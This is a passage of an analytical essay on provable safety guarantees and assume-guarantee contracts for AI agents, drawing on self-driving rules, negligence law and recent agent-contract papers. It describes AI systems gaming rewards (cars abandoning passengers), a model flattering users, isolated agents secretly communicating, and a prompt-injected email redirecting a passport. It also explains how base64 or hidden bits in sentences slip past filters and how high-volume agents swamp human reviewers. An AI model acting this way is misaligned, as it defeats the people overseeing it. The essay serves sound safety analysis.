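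Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results. That should make disagreements easier to find, but people would still have to settle them.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a general model's hazards depend on how customers use it, so its developer cannot list them in advance. The model will also face more demands than any single application, which suggests that it should meet a higher standard even though it is harder to assess. A company that uses the model only to book hospital appointments can list the hazards, because it has given up most of the model's generality.

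### Delays, crowds and conflicting duties

An unsafe change to a program may cause no harm for years, until an attacker finds the flaw. Developers can catch some harms early by installing a change on 1 per cent of machines and waiting a day before installing it on the rest. This works for a change that crashes the machine, but not for a flaw that does harm only when someone exploits it.

With a longer delay, the assumptions must also hold for longer. If the world model has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong on any given day, the earlier formula guarantees at least a 99.9 per cent chance of staying safe for ten days, but only 69 per cent for ten years.

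In a single lane, an RSS car always has a response that satisfies all its duties, but an assistant may not. Suppose one client tells it in confidence that a product is faulty, and another client is about to buy that product. The assistant owes the first client silence and the second a warning, and no response, however cautious, satisfies both duties. A developer could forbid the assistant to act for clients with opposing interests, as law firms do, but the assistant would have to recognise the conflict before learning the secret.

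Many agents can also cause harm together without any of them breaking a duty. Suppose 10,000 AI agents manage savings at a bank that holds £50 million in cash, and each promises never to withdraw more than £20,000 in a day. One withdrawal of that size is harmless, but if all the agents withdraw the maximum on the same day, the bank needs £200 million. The bank can limit the total, but then each agent's allowance depends on what the others have already taken, so the duties can no longer be defined separately for each pair of agents.

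Bloomfield and Rushby call it a *system failure* when components that all work as specified combine to cause harm. They expect AI to make such failures more likely because its command of language lets it take part in far more of social life than its designers planned. Traffic has collective problems too, such as jams, but RSS does not promise to prevent them.

### Stopping, and dealing with unequal counterparts

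A chatbot can usually stop mid-sentence safely, but stopping is riskier for an agent that is halfway through moving a hospital's patient records. Database designers solved a version of this problem by grouping changes into a *transaction*, which either finishes or leaves the data unchanged. Developers can give an agent a safe fallback in the same way if its actions are reversible, but sending an email or paying a stranger may not be.

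Refusing to act can also cause harm. If a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach, saying nothing is dangerous. A verifier would then have to show that silence is safe, which may be as hard as showing that the advice is safe.

Drivers vary less than the people and programs an assistant deals with. No driver can brake ten times harder than expected, and hardly any are trying to make the car crash. An assistant on the internet will meet attackers who try thousands of inputs and keep whichever one works. We can learn little about these attackers by measuring how people usually behave.

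An AI system may be much faster than the people who are supposed to check its work. People run out of attention as the work increases, whereas the car in front can brake just as well however many self-driving cars join the road.

### An agent and its reviewer

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to improve its software, and a human reviewer must approve each change before it goes live. The contract is:

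- *Assumption*: the reviewer rejects every unsafe change.
- *Guarantee*: no unsafe change from the agent reaches the live software.

The proof is short. The release program installs only approved changes, so if the reviewer approves no unsafe changes, no unsafe change goes live. A verifier can check the release program completely without a model of the agent.

Suppose the agent now works faster. For illustration, assume that one change in a hundred is unsafe, and that a careful review takes 20 minutes and catches 95 per cent of unsafe changes. The company works 250 days a year, and the reviewer has eight hours a day. When there are too many changes to spend 20 minutes on each, the reviewer divides the time equally among them, and the chance of catching an unsafe one falls in proportion to the time spent on it.

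| Changes a day | Minutes spent on each | Share of unsafe changes caught | Unsafe changes released in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 95% | 1.5 |
| 24 | 20 | 95% | 3 |
| 48 | 10 | 47.5% | 63 |
| 240 | 2 | 9.5% | 543 |
| 960 | ½ | 2.4% | 2,343 |

The reviewer reaches full capacity at 24 changes a day. At any higher volume, the reviewer still catches 57 unsafe changes a year, so all additional unsafe changes are released. Doubling the volume to 48 changes a day therefore multiplies the number of unsafe changes released by 21.

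The agent has done nothing wrong under the contract. It was allowed to submit each change, and unlike the purchasing agent, which misled the finance officer, it hasn't misled the reviewer. The release program also works exactly as proved.

The original assumption was too strong even before the agent sped up. At 24 changes a day, the chance that the reviewer catches every unsafe change for a year is about 5 per cent. A better contract would assume that the reviewer catches at least 95 per cent of unsafe changes when there are no more than 24 changes a day, and would require the agent to guarantee that limit. The company could test this assumption by secretly adding changes it knows are unsafe.

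But the limit has to cover all the agents together. If ten agents share the reviewer, each can keep to its own limit and the reviewer will still receive 240 changes a day.

Real reviewers may do worse than the table suggests. Bloomfield and Rushby describe *automation bias*, in which people tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely. They also cite the 1989 crash of a British Midland airliner at Kegworth, which killed 47 people. The left engine had failed, but smoke in the cabin misled the pilots into shutting down the working right engine, even though several instruments correctly showed which one was at fault. Accurate information is therefore not enough if a reviewer has already misunderstood the situation.

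A daily limit would also waste most of what the agent can do. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to produce in months. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take people 2 to 17 weeks.

Another solution is to have a program check the changes first. Suppose it can prove that 90 per cent of them are safe and never passes an unsafe one. With 240 changes a day, the reviewer then receives 24 and can read each carefully. All 600 unsafe changes a year still reach the reviewer, who misses 5 per cent of them, so the number released falls from 543 a year to 30.

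This is much better, but the program's proofs are only as good as the specification of "unsafe" that it works from. Ammann wants tools that help people audit specifications by pointing out hidden assumptions and awkward cases. That could let a small team oversee many agents. But if each change needs a new specification, the reviewer will still have too much to read.

### Is RSS a good precedent?

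Some supporters of provable AI safety use RSS to answer the objection that proof is useless for systems that deal with physical objects and people. They argue that engineers could build a provably safe car in layers, starting with an operating-system kernel proved free of certain bugs. They would add sensors with known failure rates and take the driving rules from RSS. A neural network could then drive the car, while a simple verified program blocks any action that breaks the rules.

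These supporters promise only that the car will not *cause* harm. An AI could guarantee that no harm would ever occur, whoever caused it, only if it had enough power to control everyone else. This is a strong argument for conditional guarantees, because an unconditional one would be undesirable even if it were possible. It doesn't settle which conditions are acceptable.

Critics reply that RSS leaves out most of driving. The road may be more slippery than the car estimates, the software may misread the layout of a junction, or an obstruction may force the car off the marked road. If the car's assumptions about pedestrians are wrong, it could follow every rule and still drive dangerously near them. Their main complaint is that a theorem about a simplified world leaves out the hardest part of making any physical system safe, which is showing that the real world is similar enough for the theorem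 to apply.

Supporters accept that the proof depends on its assumptions and does not solve AI safety in general. They answer that engineers already know how to estimate the risk from worn brakes or wet roads. This is a reasonable answer for cars, because there is a long record of how brakes and tyres fail. No comparable record exists for an assistant whose next task may be one it has never been given.

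The verified program that blocks forbidden actions must also be permissive enough for the system to be useful, yet strict enough that the actions it allows can be proved safe. RSS mostly avoids this dilemma because its rules concern speed and distance. With a language model, the program would have to interpret anything the model can write. For example, a user can ask for a reply in base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, and a filter that handles only English will miss its meaning.

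The filter could reject any text it cannot interpret, but a model can also hide a message in the wording of normal sentences. Even if the filter limited this to one hidden bit per sentence, a thousand sentences could carry a thousand bits, enough for an encryption key.

A proof may also need a model that nobody knows how to build. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, among other applications, an AI that screens DNA orders using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. They acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. A screening program can avoid modelling the human body by rejecting anything that resembles a known pathogen and tolerating many false alarms. This would be a valuable safeguard, but it would guarantee only that the DNA resembles nothing on the list of known pathogens,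 so a new one might pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such doubts that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is less reliable. This works only if the model's uncertainty is high where its predictions are unreliable, and they note that many machine-learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations. In theory, Bayesian inference solves this by spreading belief over many possible models and updating it as evidence arrives. The exact calculation usually takes far too much computing power, so they rely on approximations improving. An open-ended system would test those approximations severely because it meets new situations so often.

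Bloomfield and Rushby give an example, credited to Philip Koopman, of how poorly experience can prepare engineers for rare failures. One system has 100 serious faults, each of which appears once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults, each of which appears once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen nearly all the first system's faults but only about 1 per cent of the second's. Fixing every fault they have seen would make the first system much safer but barely improve the second. An open-ended system is likely to be more like the second, because its tasks are so varied.

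Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed-safe AI "speculative". They would rather assume that the AI is unreliable and surround it with simpler guards, some of which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They want these guards outside the model, because a safeguard inside it relies on the model's own picture of the world and may repeat its mistakes. They think no one can give assurance for a general-purpose model without knowing what it will be used for.

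One of their reasons now looks weak. They describe language models as "model-free", with no explicit understanding of how the world works, but that description is hard to reconcile with an agent that can rebuild a large scientific program. Their main reason is that nobody understands how these systems work internally well enough to predict their failures, and greater ability does not remove that problem.

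The two approaches are also closer than the word "speculative" suggests, because neither requires anyone to understand the inside of the AI. In Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, a verifier can check the AI's outputs against the world model. The two sides disagree about whether that world model can be good enough. On present evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby's caution seems right for general assistants, while guaranteed-safe AI is more plausible for narrow tasks with a clear specification.

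### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who designed RSS, discuss AI in general in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020). They consider the *alignment problem*, which arises when an AI pursues the goal its designers specified and produces a catastrophe they did not want. The three researchers think the usual definition is too broad, because it would count almost every technology as unsafe. For example, it would count self-driving cars as misaligned if they worked perfectly but put professional drivers out of work and caused unrest.

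They therefore separate two kinds of misalignment. Misalignment is *strategic* if the system learns to change the world to achieve its goal. It is *agnostic* if the harm comes later, as an unintended consequence of using what the system learned. They count only strategic misalignment as an AI safety problem.

One of their examples of the strategic kind is a fleet of self-driving cars that continues to learn on the road. Its designers reward it for avoiding accidents, driving smoothly and keeping close to the speed limit, but forget to specify that the cars should carry people. One day all the cars stop, and the confused passengers get out. The cars then lock their doors and drive off along the highway, scoring almost perfectly.

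The formal definition uses a *buffered environment*, which is in effect a simulator. It has the same observations and actions as the real world, but usually a simpler description of its state. An *alignment verifier* looks at a sequence of states and decides whether it is acceptable to people. A learner is *δ-non-strategic* if it learns inside the simulator and produces a policy for which

P(the verifier accepts the sequence) ≥ 1 − δ

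where the probability is also calculated inside the simulator. What the policy does in the real world does not enter the definition.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove two results. The first is that learning from a fixed set of data, as when a program learns to label photographs, is always non-strategic. The program's answers do not affect which photographs it receives, and the verifier checks only the photographs and their correct labels. So if the original data are acceptable, every possible program passes.

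The second result concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards. If a person can always tell whether a simulated sequence is acceptable, and approves at least

ln(1/ν)/δ

randomly chosen sequences without rejecting any, then the policy is δ-non-strategic with confidence 1 − ν. For a failure rate of at most one in a thousand and 95 per cent confidence, that means about 3,000 sequences. At 20 minutes each, a reviewer would need 125 working days. A limit of one in a million would take a thousand times as long.

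Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that learning from data is safe, and that learning in a simulator can be safe if a person can judge the results. They call reinforcement learning in the real world "not safe".

The reason for narrowing the problem in this way is the same as for RSS, where a promise that no accident will ever happen could be kept only if every car stayed parked. An engineer cannot use a definition that classes the car, the cow and the film-recommendation service alike as unacceptable. The distinction also helps in choosing a remedy, because a system that deliberately seeks a harmful result needs different treatment from one that causes it by accident.

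But the first theorem proves less than the word "safe" suggests. Suppose a program learns to diagnose cancer and tells every patient that they are healthy. The program passes because the verifier receives only the scans and the true diagnoses, which don't depend on what the program says. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that limiting the verifier to states makes no difference in general, presumably because a state can include a record of past actions. The states in this proof, however, leave out the program's answers, and the result depends on that omission.

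The theorem would also cover a language model that learned only by predicting text. If someone then connects the model to a bank account, its outputs will affect the world, but any resulting harm counts as agnostic or as misuse.

The simulator creates a similar problem. Suppose an agent learns to submit software changes in a simulator where the reviewer always catches 95 per cent of the unsafe ones. At 960 changes a day, 120 unsafe changes would be released in a simulated year, and the person judging the results might accept that. In a real company, that volume would overwhelm the reviewer, who would let through more than 2,300 unsafe changes a year. The harm would be agnostic by definition, although the designers could easily have foreseen it.

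This lets a developer make a system "non-strategic" by leaving the relevant variable out of the simulator. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues partly recognise the danger. They imagine a chatbot that aims to make people happy and finds that less intelligent people are happier, so it gradually lowers its users' intelligence. If the simulator doesn't track intelligence, the person judging its sequences will see only happier users. They call this "the matrix problem" and leave it to future work. Until someone solves it, a system that passes their test could still cause harm that the simulator does not show.

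The essay's warning about real-world learning has held up better than its reassurance about data. The essay describes developers training a chatbot on text, releasing it to millions of people, and improving it with rewards based on their reactions. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, showed how such a reward can go wrong.

The distinction between strategic and agnostic harm is useful for diagnosing what went wrong, but it is a poor definition of safety because it excludes too much harm that developers could foresee and prevent.

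### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme was to be the largest practical test of these ideas. Its original plan, from early 2024, was to use advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, which was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and has shifted the programme towards making society more resilient.

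ARIA also cancelled a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that ordinary frontier models were expected to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. The programme later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but the first round continues, including a project on pharmaceutical supply chains.

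Ammann now directs a £59 million programme, which is spending £22 million of that on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme also funds tools that let many AI agents build models and proofs together. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Ammann cites an earlier American programme, HACMS, in which verified software running on real machines, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, developers have so far made little use of formal verification in production AI systems.

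Software security also allows a more dependable kind of assumption, one that an attacker can't make false just by deciding to behave badly. RSS assumes that other drivers *will not* brake too hard, although they could. A proof about a firewall can assume that an attacker *cannot* guess a long random key, while still allowing the attacker to send any message.

Such assumptions can still fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. An attacker may also persuade an employee to hand over the key, and the verified firewall may then let the attacker in even though it works perfectly. The proof can rule this out only by assuming something about the employee.

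## What have contracts for language-model agents achieved so far?

A *language-model agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as programs that send email or make payments. It acts by issuing *tool calls*, which are requests to run those programs. Researchers have recently published many kinds of contract for these agents, but they use the word "contract" loosely. Some contracts state no assumption, and what researchers call a guarantee can be anything from an instruction in a prompt to a mathematical proof.

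*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) grades the rules for a single model call by how strictly the program enforces them. A rule is *prompt-only* if the program states it to the model but never checks the result. It is *code-checked* if the program tests the model's answer and rejects or repairs a bad one. It is *capability-bound* if the model cannot break it. For example, to limit a purchasing agent's spending to £1,000, a company could state the limit in the prompt, have a program check every order, or give the agent a prepaid card with £1,000 on it.

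### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, proposes one of the most detailed frameworks. A contract has four parts:

- *Preconditions* must be true before the agent starts.
- *Invariants* must stay true at every step, such as that the agent reveals no personal data.
- *Governance* rules limit the agent's actions, such as how much it may spend.
- *Recovery* steps set out how to correct a violation.

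Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. A single violation of a hard rule breaks the contract, whereas the agent may violate a soft rule, such as keeping a professional tone, if it recovers soon enough. The preconditions are the closest thing to assumptions, but they describe only the starting state and don't limit what users or other agents do later.

Because language models behave partly at random, Bhardwaj defines satisfaction with three numbers, *p*, δ and *k*. If the preconditions hold, a session must meet two conditions:

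P(the agent breaks no hard rule at any step) ≥ p

P(whenever the share of soft rules obeyed falls below 1 − δ, it recovers within k steps) ≥ p

With *p* = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and *k* = 3, at least 99 per cent of sessions must have no hard violation. In at least 99 per cent of sessions, whenever the agent satisfies fewer than nine tenths of the soft rules, it must also return to that level within three steps.

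Recovery matters because small error rates add up over many steps. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of a violation at each step, independent of other steps, and recovery repairs 95 per cent of violations. Over 100 steps, the chance of an unrepaired violation is at most 5 per cent (100 × 0.01 × 0.05), compared with about 63 per cent without recovery. A developer still has to measure how often a real agent complies and recovers.

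The 200 scenarios, 7 models and 1,980 sessions in the paper's summary come from two separate tests. The 200 scenarios are invented records of what an agent might have done, with the violations already labelled, and the test that used them involved no language model. The software found every violation, which shows that it applies the rules as written.

The 1,980 sessions did use live models, and all tested the same contract for a financial adviser. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged whether the agents complied. Only 420 of the sessions covered all seven models. In half of these, the agent saw the contract and a monitor checked its compliance at every turn. In the other half, there was no contract or monitor. On average, the agents obeyed 97.3 per cent of the hard rules with the contract and monitor and 96.1 per cent without them, and the difference was statistically significant for only two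 models.

Even these averages make compliance look better than it was. Under the contract, Mistral Large 3 obeyed 88.2 per cent of the hard rules, which meant about four violations per six-turn session, although a single violation breaks the contract. The monitor recorded hard violations but did not attempt to correct them.

Agents obeyed fewer of the soft rules with the contract (82.9 per cent) than without it (98.2 per cent). Bhardwaj argues that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unseen. But Bhardwaj also reports running the same evaluator over the sessions without a contract and finding at most 0.3 soft violations per session, compared with five to seven in the sessions with one. If the evaluator checked the same rules in both, the agents behaved worse with the contract. The paper's sequel gives a different explanation, that the comparison finds almost no violations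 without a contract "by construction". Neither explanation suggests that the contract made agents follow soft rules better.

Bhardwaj also had a commercial interest in the framework. The paper lists Bhardwaj as a senior manager at the consultancy Accenture and omits details of the software, citing a pending patent. The sequel describes the patent claim as withdrawn and comes with open-source code, so other researchers can now check the method.

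### Blocking an action before it happens

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that uses assume-guarantee contracts in the strict sense. It monitors an agent's tool calls and blocks any that would break a guarantee. In the paper's example, an agent may issue a refund only after approval, and only up to $42. If the agent has approval but tries to refund $50, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves.

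The assumption in a ContrAgent contract can cover anything the agent does not control, including tool results, user input and the actions of other agents. The monitor reports a failed assumption separately from a broken guarantee. It can also withhold a message or result that would make the assumption false, whereas a plain contract would release the agent from its guarantee, but it cannot undo what a tool has already done. The refund contract uses none of these features because it makes no assumptions.

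Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service tasks from seven fields, including banking and healthcare. The rules permitted some tasks and forbade others. The table shows the average results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
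| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. Xiao and Liu work at Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of its software, but the gap is large enough to be convincing. If a rule can be stated exactly in terms of tool calls, enforcing it with a program is much better than putting it in the prompt.

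The monitor is less useful against harm that involves no forbidden tool call. In recorded attacks that used instructions hidden in emails or search results, the contracts would have cut the success rate from 18 to 5.3 per cent. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved no malicious tool call, and some only changed what the agent told the user.

Other frameworks also concentrate on the agent's own conduct:

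- *VIGIL* (2026) monitors whether agents follow the written specifications of their "skills", which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. It found 95.8 per cent of violations, and 89.6 per cent of its alarms were correct.
- *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) lists the acceptable outcomes of a business task, including declining it or passing it to a person, and then grades what the agent did. Its preconditions cover matters such as the caller's authority and the evidence the agent needs.
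- Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, limit an agent's time and resources. If the agent delegates work, the budgets it hands out must fit within its own. They leave formal verification to future work, and note that stopping a model partway through a call would need support from the companies that run the models.

Ye and Tan's budget rule could help with the overloaded human reviewer described earlier. If one agent created ten others, they would have to share its allowance of 24 software changes a day instead of each getting their own. The rule would not help if the ten agents belonged to unrelated companies.

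### Proving each action safe

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives the strongest guarantee so far. It requires the agent to supply a formal proof with every tool call. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, using the contract and a description of what each tool can do. It runs the call only if the proof is correct, so an agent that can't find a proof can't make the call. The untrusted agent does the harder part, because finding a proof can be difficult but checking one is easy.

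In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because there is no valid proof that it satisfies the contract. Later the agent tries to send the passport to another address because an email told it to, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock can block both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the trick, because neither action satisfies the contract.

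Ciliberto and colleagues prove in Lean, a proof-checking language, that the contract's conditions hold at every moment for any agent, even a hostile one. RSS has a similar advantage because it doesn't restrict how a car drives until the situation becomes dangerous.

The assumptions are instead about the agent's surroundings. The Airlock must keep the agent isolated, and the tool descriptions must be accurate. The budget guarantee holds only if the booking service never charges more than the agreed amount. For hotel quality, the two sides agree in advance to accept the rating a chosen model gives with a chosen prompt, so the proof guarantees a recorded rating of 7 but not a good hotel. The contract also doesn't cover what the consulate does with the passport.

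Proof-Carrying Contracts cover one agent under one contract, so they don't yet show what several agents will do together.

### Agents that fail together

Bhardwaj's first paper has a rule for chaining agents. Each agent's output, together with a condition on the handover, must satisfy the next agent's preconditions. If two agents keep their contracts with probabilities *p* and *q*, and the handover works with probability *h*, the chain succeeds with probability at least *p* × *q* × *h*. For five agents that are each 95 per cent reliable, with four handovers that each work 98 per cent of the time, that minimum is about 71 per cent.

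The multiplication assumes that, once an agent receives acceptable input, its chance of success doesn't depend on what happened inside the previous agent. This is doubtful if both agents run on the same model, because they may share blind spots.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the assumption on retail and financial tasks and scored the answers with ordinary code. In 6,000 of these tasks, one copy of a Mistral model passed its work to another copy. At least one copy failed on 2,418 tasks, and both failed on 2,177 of those, or 90 per cent.

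| Outcome | Expected if failures were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |

Assuming that the agents fail independently is too pessimistic if the task needs both to succeed, but dangerously optimistic if the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes. In this test, the second copy failed on 92 per cent of the tasks that the first had failed, so a company using it as a safety check would get far less protection than independence would imply.

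Some of the overlap may come from the handover, since bad work from the first agent makes the second one's task harder. But when three workers did the same task without seeing each other's answers, two copies of the same model still failed together on more than 80 per cent of the tasks that either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced the association but did not remove it. Whether the two different models came from the same company made no consistent difference. The replacement models also differed in ability, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction came from different blind spots.

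### Why the certified floor is so low

Bhardwaj and colleagues also show how to certify a group of agents without assuming that their failures are independent. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the guarantee weakens with each agent added, as it did for ScenicProver's combined contracts. For four agents that each succeed on 75 per cent of tasks, the guarantee is zero, because each could fail on a different quarter of the tasks.

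The method narrows the possibilities by measuring how often agents succeed together. Four agents have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A program searches every assignment of probabilities to these patterns that is consistent with the measurements and reports the lowest possible chance that all four succeed, called the *certified floor*.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to four workers running on the same model. All four succeeded together on 53.28 per cent of 717 tasks. Their answers went into a vote, but the probability that all agents succeed together would also determine the reliability of a chain in which every agent must succeed.

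| What they measured | Certified floor | Floor if the measured rates were exact |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker and each pair (10 rates) | 0.2455 | 0.5077 |
| The same, plus each group of three (14 rates) | 0.4116 | 0.5272 |

The right-hand column shows that most of the gap comes from sampling error. If the measured rates were exact, the floor would be within about 0.03 of the observed rate even under the least favourable pattern of failures. But with only 717 tasks, each rate has a margin of error, and the margins must be wide enough to contain all the true rates at once with 95 per cent confidence. The program then searches for the worst combination within those margins. Adding the groups of three raises the floor so much because it rules out many bad combinations.

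More tasks would raise the floor further, but not above the workers' true rate of joint success, which is probably a little over one half. A developer who can run the whole group can just count its successes, and 382 in 717 tasks support a floor of about 0.50 with the same confidence. The more elaborate method is useful mainly when nobody has tested the complete group.

The certificate covers only the tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents that the developer tested. Agents that began to cooperate after the test could fail together far more often than the developer measured. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR found that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with each other, so isolation is also an assumption that needs checking.

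### Who makes assumptions about other agents?

| Framework | What it assumes | What it promises | Support for the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhardwaj | The starting state and, in a chain, acceptable input | The agent keeps its rules with a stated probability | Measured, with attempts at correction |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Test tasks are independent and typical | All agents succeed at no less than a stated rate | Proved statistical bound on test results |
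| Xiao and colleagues | Optional limits on tools, users and other agents | The agent makes no forbidden tool call | Enforced at run time |
| Ciliberto and colleagues | A sound Airlock and accurate tool descriptions | The contract's conditions always hold | Proved, and enforced at run time |

Of the frameworks described here, only ContrAgent has an explicit place for assumptions about what other agents do during a task, and its refund example leaves it empty. Bhardwaj's chain rule includes a narrower assumption, that the previous agent hands over acceptable work. The other frameworks mainly constrain the agent itself or agents working for it. Xiao and colleagues say that two similar systems, FORGE and Agent-C, also don't separate assumptions about the environment from the agent's guarantees.

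Contracts between agents can do more than this when there is an exact mathematical description of how each agent behaves, which nobody has for a language model. Rafael Dewes and Rayna Dimitrova proposed such contracts in 2025 for systems without language models. Each agent has its own task, they share a safety requirement, and formulas measure how well they meet these goals. The contracts describe how the agents must coordinate to get the best overall result whatever the environment does, which lets a verifier check each agent separately.

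Constraining each agent's own tool calls makes sense for now, because a program can enforce the constraints without predicting what other agents will do. But these constraints don't cover harm that agents cause together, such as the bank run described earlier, which could happen even if every agent proved that it kept to its own withdrawal limit.

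## Can reasonable behaviour be defined outside traffic?

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) defines a driver's duty of care in numbers. To give a similar guarantee for an AI system that negotiates, advises or spends money, someone would have to define reasonable conduct in those activities.

A definition of reasonable behaviour may be precise but impossible for a machine to check. Even if a machine can check it, other agents may be unable to rely on it when they plan, because they can't tell in advance what it will require. RSS avoids these problems in a single lane because the safe distance is a formula, a car can calculate it from a few measurements, and the designers of the car behind know how hard the car in front may brake.

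### What the law means by reasonable care

In England, the United States and other common-law countries, someone who sues for negligence must usually prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused them harm. The duty determines whom people have to be careful about. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it. A friend had bought the drink, so she had no contract with anyone. The House of Lords held that the manufacturer could still owe her a duty, because people must take reasonable care not to injure anyone they can foresee their actions will closely affect.

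A court decides whether a defendant breached the duty by asking what a reasonable person would have done. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) traces this standard to *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837). Menlove had built a haystack near a neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. When it did, his lawyers argued that he had followed his own best judgement. The court rejected that test because it would vary from person to person, and held him to the care of "a man of ordinary prudence".

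Ordinary prudence can require more than most people do. In 1928, two tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm off the American coast. The tugs had no working radios and missed the forecasts, but few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable. In a passage Arbel quotes, Hand wrote that some precautions are so imperative "that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

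Judges have sometimes tried to replace the standard with a definite rule. In 1927, the US Supreme Court considered the death of a driver, Goodman, at a railway crossing with a poor view of the track. Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who can't be sure whether a train is coming must stop and, if necessary, get out and look. Seven years later, the Court heard the case of Pokora, a truck driver who had stopped and listened but had not got out at a crossing where parked freight cars blocked the view. Justice Cardozo pointed out that a train could arrive while the driver was walking back to the truck, so getting out might be useless or even dangerous. The Court left it to a jury to decide whether Pokora had been careful enough.

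Holmes's rule had the same form as an RSS rule, a condition followed by a required response. It failed because Holmes had one kind of crossing in mind but the rule applied to all of them. RSS rules avoid this only because researchers prove each one for a single scenario.

Lawyers call a requirement a *rule* if it states in advance what counts as compliance, and a *standard* if it leaves that to judgement. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a spill in a grocery store. The law requires staff to take reasonable care, which depends on the circumstances, rather than to clean up the spill within three minutes. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to draft and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is worth drafting when the same situation comes up often. Cars follow one another constantly, which justifies a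 great deal of work on defining the safe distance. An AI system negotiating an unusual lease may be in a situation that never occurs again, so a specific rule for it would be harder to justify.

People learn exactly what a standard required only after an accident, so RSS was designed to set numbers in advance. Human drivers can tolerate the uncertainty because they roughly agree on what counts as careful driving.

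### Ranking the rules of the road

Even in traffic, reasonable drivers sometimes break one rule to keep another. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, most people will cross a solid white line to pass it once the road is clear. The *rulebooks* that Dalrymple and colleagues want for self-driving cars handle such conflicts by ranking the rules. Andrea Censi and colleagues, who proposed rulebooks in 2019, allow the ranking to be partial, so whoever writes a rulebook can put safety above comfort without saying whether comfort matters more than courtesy.

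*Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (Phan-Minh, Cai and Murray, 2019) argues that a partial ranking does not always determine what the car will do, and that nobody can prove the car behaves correctly because rulebooks make no explicit assumptions about other road users. The paper instead proposes an *assume-guarantee profile*, which has the form of an assume-guarantee contract but specifies priorities instead of limits on movement. The assumption is a set of rankings that other agents might have, and the guarantee is that the car will act on one particular ranking of its own.

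To compare two actions, the car counts how many desirable properties each would satisfy at each level of the ranking, starting from the top. Suppose safety is at the top, avoiding deadlock is in the middle, and fuel efficiency, comfort and courtesy are at the bottom. An action that is safe, avoids deadlock and saves fuel scores (1, 1, 1). An action that is safe, comfortable and courteous but leaves the car stuck scores (1, 0, 2). The two tie on safety, so the car chooses the first because it avoids deadlock, and ignores the bottom level. Phan-Minh and colleagues prove that if the ranking has a suitable structure, every method of comparison that meets their conditions gives the same order. If safety ranks first, avoiding deadlock second and obeying the law third, the car may cross the white line to pass the lorry if that is safe.

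They suggest that a governing body could impose the top of the ranking and let manufacturers decide the rest. A car would then have to avoid making a collision inevitable, and obey traffic law except to prevent such a collision or to get out of a deadlock safely. An action is blameworthy if it violates the agent's own guarantee and thereby makes another agent's assumption false, with an unwanted result.

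This is easy to write down but much harder to check than RSS. The car relies on the paper's *oracle*, a component that predicts which properties each action would satisfy, and nobody knows how to build a perfect one. A property is also either satisfied or not, so a scratched bumper and a fatal crash count equally as failures of safety.
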